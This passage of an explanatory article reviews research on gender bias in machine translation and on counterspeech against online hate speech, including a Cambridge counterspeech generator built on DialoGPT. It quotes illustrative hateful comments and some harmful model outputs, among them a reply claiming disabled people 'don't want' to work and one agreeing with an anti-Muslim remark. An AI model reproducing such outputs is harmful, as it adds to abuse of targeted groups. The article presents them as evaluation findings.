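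They also found a way to avoid almost all of the loss in quality. The original system translates a sentence, a program lists versions of that translation with different gender endings, and the adapted system chooses among them. Accuracy reached 81.7% with a loss of 0.2 BLEU points. The method also works on other companies' translations without access to their software, and it raised Google Translate's German accuracy from 59.4% to 80.0%.

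### Should a translator be less biased than its data?

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI called on developers to deal with biases in data before training, and British government guidance told them to use only fair datasets. In part of the paper, Tomalin and colleagues argue that this is impossible for some systems without badly damaging their performance. They blame these demands on a cultural divide between the people who build AI systems and the people who discuss them in boardrooms.

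They are right that the rule is too general, but three crude methods failing on one task cannot show that cleaning data never works. Their own remedy is also a dataset that people balanced before using it for training. A better rule would require developers to test a system's output and let them decide at what stage to correct it.

Such tests would need to be broad, because adaptation addresses only the biases that someone has thought to write examples for. Adapting a system with sentences about people finishing their work is unlikely to change how it handles the sexualised language that Ullmann found around "girl", and WinoMT would not reveal the problem.

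The paper also considers the more basic objection that data which accurately reflects how a society speaks may not be biased at all, so "debiasing" it would introduce a bias. On this view, anyone who dislikes sexist language should persuade speakers to change and leave the software alone.

This objection does not apply when the English sentence refers to the doctor as "she". *Arzt* is then the wrong word, whatever the employment statistics are. WinoMT consists of sentences with such clues, so the gains in accuracy are worth having whether or not one thinks translations should reflect society.

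The objection is more serious for ambiguous sentences, but it assumes that the output matches society. *Gender bias in machine learning* (2025) distinguishes a masculine translation of "plumber", which reflects a British trade that is 98% male, from a masculine translation of "professor", a job in which only 56% are men. Even for plumbers, a system that always chooses the masculine is wrong about every woman in the trade. Offering both forms avoids having to guess, at least in short sentences.

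Tomalin and colleagues favour what they call a cautious technological utopianism. They hope that less biased translations will encourage less biased language, much as speed cameras encourage people to drive more responsibly. The comparison overstates the likely influence of translation software, since drivers slow down for cameras largely because they fear a fine. They admit that their hope might look naive, and they offer no evidence that users' language would change.

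The evidence of a direct cost to users is better. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) studied people working with translations and found that accurate feminine versions took more revision and so cost more. The added cost gives companies a reason to fix the problem even if nobody's attitudes change.

The experiments also covered only masculine and feminine forms. The authors acknowledged this limit and explained that many languages with grammatical gender had no widely accepted non-binary forms. A system could therefore score 100% on their test and still have no suitable way to refer to a non-binary person.

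### Google's reactive fixes

Ullmann told Eddington that Google had made some changes, but "it's all been reactive," with the company looking into problems after people complained. She added that Google was slowly catching up, and that covering so many language pairs would take linguists who knew the languages' grammar.

The chronology broadly supports Ullmann. In 2014, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger described raising the problem with Google and other language-processing experts at a workshop. After about 20 minutes they told her, "We can fix that!" The *Daily Mail* asked in 2017 whether Google Translate was sexist, and according to the trade publication Slator, Google published its first blog post on reducing the bias in December 2018.

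One pair of Finnish sentences shows the weakness of piecemeal fixes. The pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". In February 2020, Tomalin and colleagues found that Google Translate made a doctor "she" and a nurse "he". They attributed this reversal of the stereotype to recent criticism. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025), Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered the same sentences and got a male doctor and a female nurse. Neither translation was gender-neutral like the Finnish.

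### Large language models

The systems in the 2021 paper are now outdated, and many people translate with large language models instead. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers and found broad agreement that these models still reinforce stereotypes and default to masculine forms. They doubt that any single technical remedy will work. Ullmann's chapter was more hopeful and presented bias as a problem that several disciplines could solve together.

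For *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) tested sentences much like the Cambridge templates but without the pronoun, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". They translated them into German with two language models, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, and two translation services, DeepL and Google Translate. On average, 67% of the translations were masculine and 17% feminine, although women are the majority in a third of the occupations. When the sentence contained "their work", GPT-4o still used the masculine 83% of the time and never produced a neutral version.

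More recent studies have found similar results. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that every system it tested preferred masculine job titles when translating from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages such as Spanish and French. In translation into Basque, gender had a weaker and less consistent effect. *ConGA* (2026) also found a masculine default in translation from English into Italian.

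Language models have improved more on sentences that state the gender. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, translated 288 German sentences into seven languages. The German nouns mark gender, as in *die Managerin*, so the gender is not ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy in all seven languages, with 95.8% in Spanish against 66.8% for Google Translate. Its accuracy in Russian was only 55.4%, although the scoring software counted a word as an error when it could not classify it. Users can also ask a language model for translations in every possible gender, which conventional translation software does not allow. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues did this, GPT-4o gave more varied and more neutral translations, but EuroLLM mostly failed to produce usable ones.

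Later research also supports the idea of correcting a system after its main training, with some qualifications. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a small language model on translation from English into Italian. Further training on large amounts of ordinary text and translations did not help. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses, raised accuracy for women from the original model's 23% to 52%, but lowered accuracy for men from 81% to 73%.

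To check whether the model was using the pronoun or just guessing well, the researchers also changed "he" to "she" in otherwise identical sentences and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender. Instruction tuning raised the share of correct pairs from 13% to 37%. When the pronoun was a neutral "they", the tuned model chose the masculine 75% of the time, down from 85% before tuning. The underlying model dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the best of 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

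Unlike the 388 Cambridge sentences, the tuning examples were for translation in general. Manna and colleagues could not tell which part of the process had reduced the bias. They consider instruction tuning promising, but they count Saunders and Byrne's adaptation among earlier remedies that were only partly effective and hard to scale to modern systems.

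## Answering hate speech with counterspeech

Counterspeech, the practice of answering hateful or false speech, needs no classifier and no cooperation from the platform. Suppose a local newspaper posts a story about Amira's bakery, and Dan comments: "Muslims come here, live off benefits and give nothing back." Four people answer him:

| Strategy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Correcting a fact | "She employs nine people. It's in the second paragraph." |
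| Warning of consequences | "Your profile names your employer, Dan. They can read this too." |
| Appealing to empathy | "My parents got comments like this when they opened their shop. Mum was scared to go to work." |
| Using humour | "Nothing back? I've put on a stone since she opened." |

The correction works only if Dan cares about being right, and he can always reply that Amira is an exception. The warning might stop him from posting but leave his views unchanged. The story about the shop is meant to make him imagine the person reading his comment. The joke is mostly for everyone else, since it shows them that Amira's neighbours like her.

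Susan Benesch and colleagues included all four in a list of eight strategies in 2016. The others are pointing out hypocrisy, denouncing the speech, using images, and affiliation, which means appealing to a shared identity. According to an essay in Darwin College's *Darwin and Conflict*, the eight strategies are successful, but hostile replies tend to escalate the hatred. The essay is probably Ullmann's, because it has the same title as a talk she gave at the college in November 2021.

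### From workshop to book

Ullmann turned to counterspeech after working on the quarantine proposal. She told CRASSH that the team had explored several remedies for hate speech, but that the most appealing were always those users could "easily deploy themselves".

On 29 September 2021 she organised an online workshop on understanding and automating counterspeech. Cambridge Language Sciences (2021) listed thirteen speakers, including philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists and campaigners. Nadine Strossen and Kenneth Stern, two American critics of censorship, joined one of the discussions. Another session began with a talk by Christos Christodoulopoulos of Amazon's Alexa team. People also abuse voice assistants, so their makers have to decide how the assistants should respond.

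Four of the speakers later wrote for Ullmann and Tomalin's *Counterspeech* (2024), which Routledge published in December 2023 and made free to read online. Ullmann wrote the introduction and Tomalin the conclusion. She told CRASSH that it was the first anthology devoted entirely to counterspeech. Its eight chapters fall into three parts:

- **Approaches.** Sebastian Zollner analyses counterspeech as a form of online interaction, Laura Caponetto and Bianca Cepollaro apply the philosophy of language, and Joshua Garland and Catherine Buerger combine fieldwork with computational methods.
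- **Context.** Babak Bahador writes on persuasion, Susana Costa, Bruno Mendes da Silva and Mirian Tavares on video games, and Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou on law.
- **Automation and the future.** Tomalin, James Roy and Shane Weisz cover automated counterspeech, and Erin Saltman and Munir Zamir cover work against violent extremism.

IDDP's *Counterspeech as Persuasion and Media Effects* (2023) lists Bahador's four audiences as hate groups, violent extremists, the vulnerable and the public. A reply may affect each differently. The joke about Amira's cakes, for example, might please the public but only irritate a committed racist.

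Mchangama and Alkiviadou object to governments threatening platforms with steep fines if they don't remove hate speech quickly. According to the summary by The Future of Free Speech, the organisation Mchangama runs, they link a worldwide decline in free speech to technology companies' growing power to remove content. They want regulators to give counterspeech a much larger role. But this link is a correlation, and free speech can decline for many reasons unrelated to content moderation.

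### Denying, blocking and bending

Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, ask which reply suits which kind of remark. In their example, John sees an acquaintance, Sarah, in a large car and says that she can't park it because women can't drive. His friend Arthur can deny this and offer evidence.

Suppose John says instead that Sarah will no doubt have her husband park it. He has said nothing openly sexist, but his listeners understand the same thing. Philosophers use the term "common ground" for what the people in a conversation accept for the purposes of that conversation. An implied claim usually enters the common ground unless somebody objects. After that, jokes about women drivers become easier to make, and a man may hesitate to mention that his girlfriend taught him to drive.

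Denial works badly here. If Arthur answers "I don't think so", he rejects only the prediction about the husband. He could go on to say that Sarah drives very well for a woman. Caponetto and Cepollaro discuss two better replies:

- **Blocking** brings the hidden claim into the open. Arthur asks, "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman?" John must now defend the claim or drop it. The philosopher Rae Langton, who spoke at Ullmann's workshop, gave this move its name.
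- **Bending** deliberately misreads the remark. Arthur agrees that Sarah should let her husband park, because he is terrible at it and needs the practice. If John plays along, the conversation continues on the assumption that some women drive better than some men.

Blocking has a drawback, because Arthur has to state the stereotype to reject it. Caponetto and Cepollaro cite research suggesting that people are more inclined to believe an association that comes easily to mind. Bending can avoid the repetition and gives John a way to back down without embarrassment, but it also lets him escape responsibility for what he meant.

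Bending seems better suited to a conversation among friends than to a comment thread. It relies on John not wanting to look sexist in front of people he knows, and someone posting anonymously has little reputation to lose. Strangers may also miss the irony and think that Arthur agrees. Bending would be little use against Dan's comment anyway, because he stated his prejudice outright.

A denial is not the right answer to every explicit remark either. Caponetto and Cepollaro point out that replying "That's not true" to a slur does not address the problem with it, which is that it treats a group of people as inferior.

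### Who should reply, and to what

"Truly anyone can be a counterspeaker!" Ullmann told CRASSH, but the risks of replying vary greatly from person to person. Caponetto and Cepollaro note that people may dismiss a woman who challenges a sexist remark as humourless, and that a Black man who confronts a racist may face violence. Someone who challenges a remark by their boss could lose their job. If Amira has to answer Dan herself, counterspeech gives her more work on top of the insult.

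The Darwin College essay acknowledges that counterspeech can be lonely and dispiriting. One answer is to do it in groups, as members of the #iamhere network do. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Counterspeech annotated bib 2024* (2024) summarises research on one such group, whose members said that belonging to it gave them the courage to reply more often. They also planned their replies around Facebook's algorithms and wrote for the general public rather than for the people posting hate. Such planning matters because a platform that promotes lively discussions may show Dan's comment to more people as it gets more replies.

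Ullmann values counterspeech partly because it works "without censorship and deletion", as she told CRASSH. Dan's comment does stay up, but the reply that mentions his employer is also an attempt to silence him through fear. Some counterspeech therefore restricts speech in practice.

She does not think counterspeech can fully replace the law. According to Eddington, she believes in free speech but thinks that people should not be allowed to say certain things, and that making everything illegal is no solution. The interview gives no examples of what she would ban. Her position leaves counterspeech to address the large amount of speech that is hateful but lawful, which probably includes Dan's remark about benefits.

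The question she heard in Istanbul, about governments that want hate speech, is a problem for this position, because such a government will not enforce a ban against itself. Ullmann told Eddington that the problem also arises in democracies. She said that Donald Trump had increased divisions in the United States. She also asked, without offering an answer, what people should do when their head of state uses hate speech in speeches and on social media.

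Counterspeech has the advantage in such a country that citizens can attempt it without official help, but it also has limits. Paid writers have no sincere opinion to change, and a person who answers a minister may risk arrest. Caponetto and Cepollaro say that if a candidate makes a racist claim in a presidential debate, the rival candidate may have a duty to deny it forcefully. That presupposes a rival who is free to speak. Elsewhere, counterspeakers can realistically hope only to show other citizens who disagree that they are not alone.

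### Does counterspeech work?

Eddington's profile of Ullmann describes counterspeech as a proven remedy for hate speech and recommends answering with empathy instead of aggression. The best-known field experiment, published by Dominik Hangartner and colleagues in 2021, partly supports this. They randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to one of four groups. One group received replies that appealed to empathy, one received warnings about consequences, one received humorous replies, and a control group received no replies.

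Over the next four weeks, users in the empathy group posted fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and deleted more of their old ones, by 0.2. A standard deviation measures how much users typically differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect, so the Darwin College essay overstated the evidence by presenting all eight strategies as successful.

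A small effect could still be worthwhile, because a reply takes little effort and a platform has millions of users. But fewer hateful tweets over four weeks do not prove that anyone's beliefs changed, and beliefs usually take much longer to change. The essay gives the example of Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group notorious for its hatred of gay people, after long discussions with strangers on Twitter.

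Ullmann puts more weight on bystanders. In the abstract for a talk at the Cambridge Festival, Ullmann (2022) wrote that people who see someone else intervene are less likely to use harmful language themselves. The Darwin College essay makes a similar claim and cites a 2018 experiment by Amalia Álvarez-Benjumea and Fabian Winter. Their participants posted less hate speech when some earlier hateful comments had been removed from the discussion they saw. That is evidence for moderate deletion, which counterspeech is supposed to make unnecessary. The result also suggests that people adjust to what others seem to accept, which is how counterspeech would have to influence bystanders. But it doesn't show that a reply has the same effect as a removal.

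Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) reviewed the wider literature, comparing social science research on counterspeech with computer scientists' attempts to generate it. They found that results were inconsistent and that some successes applied only in particular settings, and suggested that short experiments, small samples and the lack of a standard design might be responsible. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in a philosophical survey also called *Counterspeech*, warn that well-meant replies can easily misfire or backfire.

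Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Some counterspeakers want to persuade the person who posted the hate, while others want to calm an argument or support the person attacked. If Amira reads the story about the frightened shopkeeper and feels less alone, the reply has done her some good even if Dan posts again tomorrow. Hangartner's team measured what the hateful users did next, so their results cannot show whether the replies helped the people under attack, which may matter more to someone in Amira's position.

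On this evidence, Ullmann is right that counterspeech can work, and empathy is the best-supported approach. But calling counterspeech an "effective remedy" without qualification overstates the evidence. The Twitter experiment cannot support the stronger claim in the book's publicity that counterspeech can be "much more powerful" than blocking and censorship, because its control group received no intervention.

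### The counterspeech generator

A program that drafts replies could reduce the burden on human counterspeakers. Ullmann told CRASSH that automation was "extremely useful" but that researchers also needed to understand what makes counterspeech effective, including its context and audience. The Darwin College essay favours an app or browser extension that detects hate speech and suggests a response, leaving the user to write the final version. This would help people who want to respond but don't know what to say.

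Ullmann developed a counterspeech generator with others, whom CSaP does not name. In the abstract for her February 2025 seminar, she said it was designed to produce "diverse counter responses" to different forms of online harm, but gave no technical details or test results.

Shane Weisz, a master's student who later co-wrote the book's chapter on automation, built the best-documented Cambridge system in a project that Tomalin proposed and supervised. The system shows how a counterspeech generator works, but it may not be the one CSaP means. Weisz (2022) does not thank Ullmann in *Automating Counterspeech in Dialogue Systems*, and the system fits her description poorly because it dealt only with hate speech and its replies were notably repetitive.

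Weisz began with DialoGPT, a small language model that Microsoft researchers had trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. He trained it further in two stages, much as Saunders and Byrne had done with their translation system. The first stage used about 33,000 replies by ordinary people to hate speech from Gab, a social network that attracted users banned from Twitter. The second used about 4,000 replies written under the supervision of staff from the charity Stop Hate UK.

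When Weisz entered a comment saying that Muslims were not welcome, the original model generated a reply that agreed and added, "I don't know why you're being downvoted." After the extra training, it generated a reply saying that most Muslims in Britain were contributing members of society. The average software-calculated toxicity score of its replies fell from 60.1% to 12.8%, close to the 9.3% for the charity's replies.

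Weisz then asked 36 people to rate replies to 30 hateful comments on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each comment had one reply from the system and one from the charity's dataset.

| Replies | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's dataset | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Weisz's system | 3.15 | 3.38 |

The typical machine reply was therefore rated almost as highly as the typical human one. But the human replies themselves barely exceeded a rating of 3, which meant that a reply was appropriate but possibly generic or unconvincing. The raters also disagreed with each other a good deal.

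The system's worst replies were much worse than the charity's. In answer to a claim that people with Down's syndrome can't work, it wrote that many can but "just don't want to do it". An organisation that posted this automatically would add to the abuse. Weisz concluded that a person should check the replies before anyone posts them.

The training also made the model's replies in ordinary conversation argumentative. Almost 15% of them began with "I don't think it's fair to", and one disputed a harmless remark that a football match had provided the best drama of the World Cup. As with the translation system, the new training had erased some of the model's earlier learning, and Weisz suggested trying the same remedy, elastic weight consolidation.

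Current language models are far more capable than DialoGPT and can write varied, specific replies on request. Fluency is no longer the main difficulty, although the Darwin College essay predicted that linguistic complexity would probably remain an obstacle for AI. A well-written reply can still fail because a machine wrote it. The sentence about the frightened mother is persuasive because somebody's mother really was frightened, and it would be deceptive if a program had invented her.

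Counterspeakers themselves have raised this concern. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 social media users, and found both worries about authenticity and interest in AI help. *CounterQuill* (2024) describes a tool that addresses this problem by helping people write their own replies. After an expert workshop in February 2025, Obermaier, Buerger and Frischlich warned in their report *The role of AI in Counterspeech* that AI-written replies may provoke mistrust or a backlash.

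Weisz's ratings do not establish how serious that risk is, because his raters judged replies in a survey. He did not send any replies to people who had posted hate speech or ask its targets whether the replies helped. No such trial of Ullmann's generator is known either.
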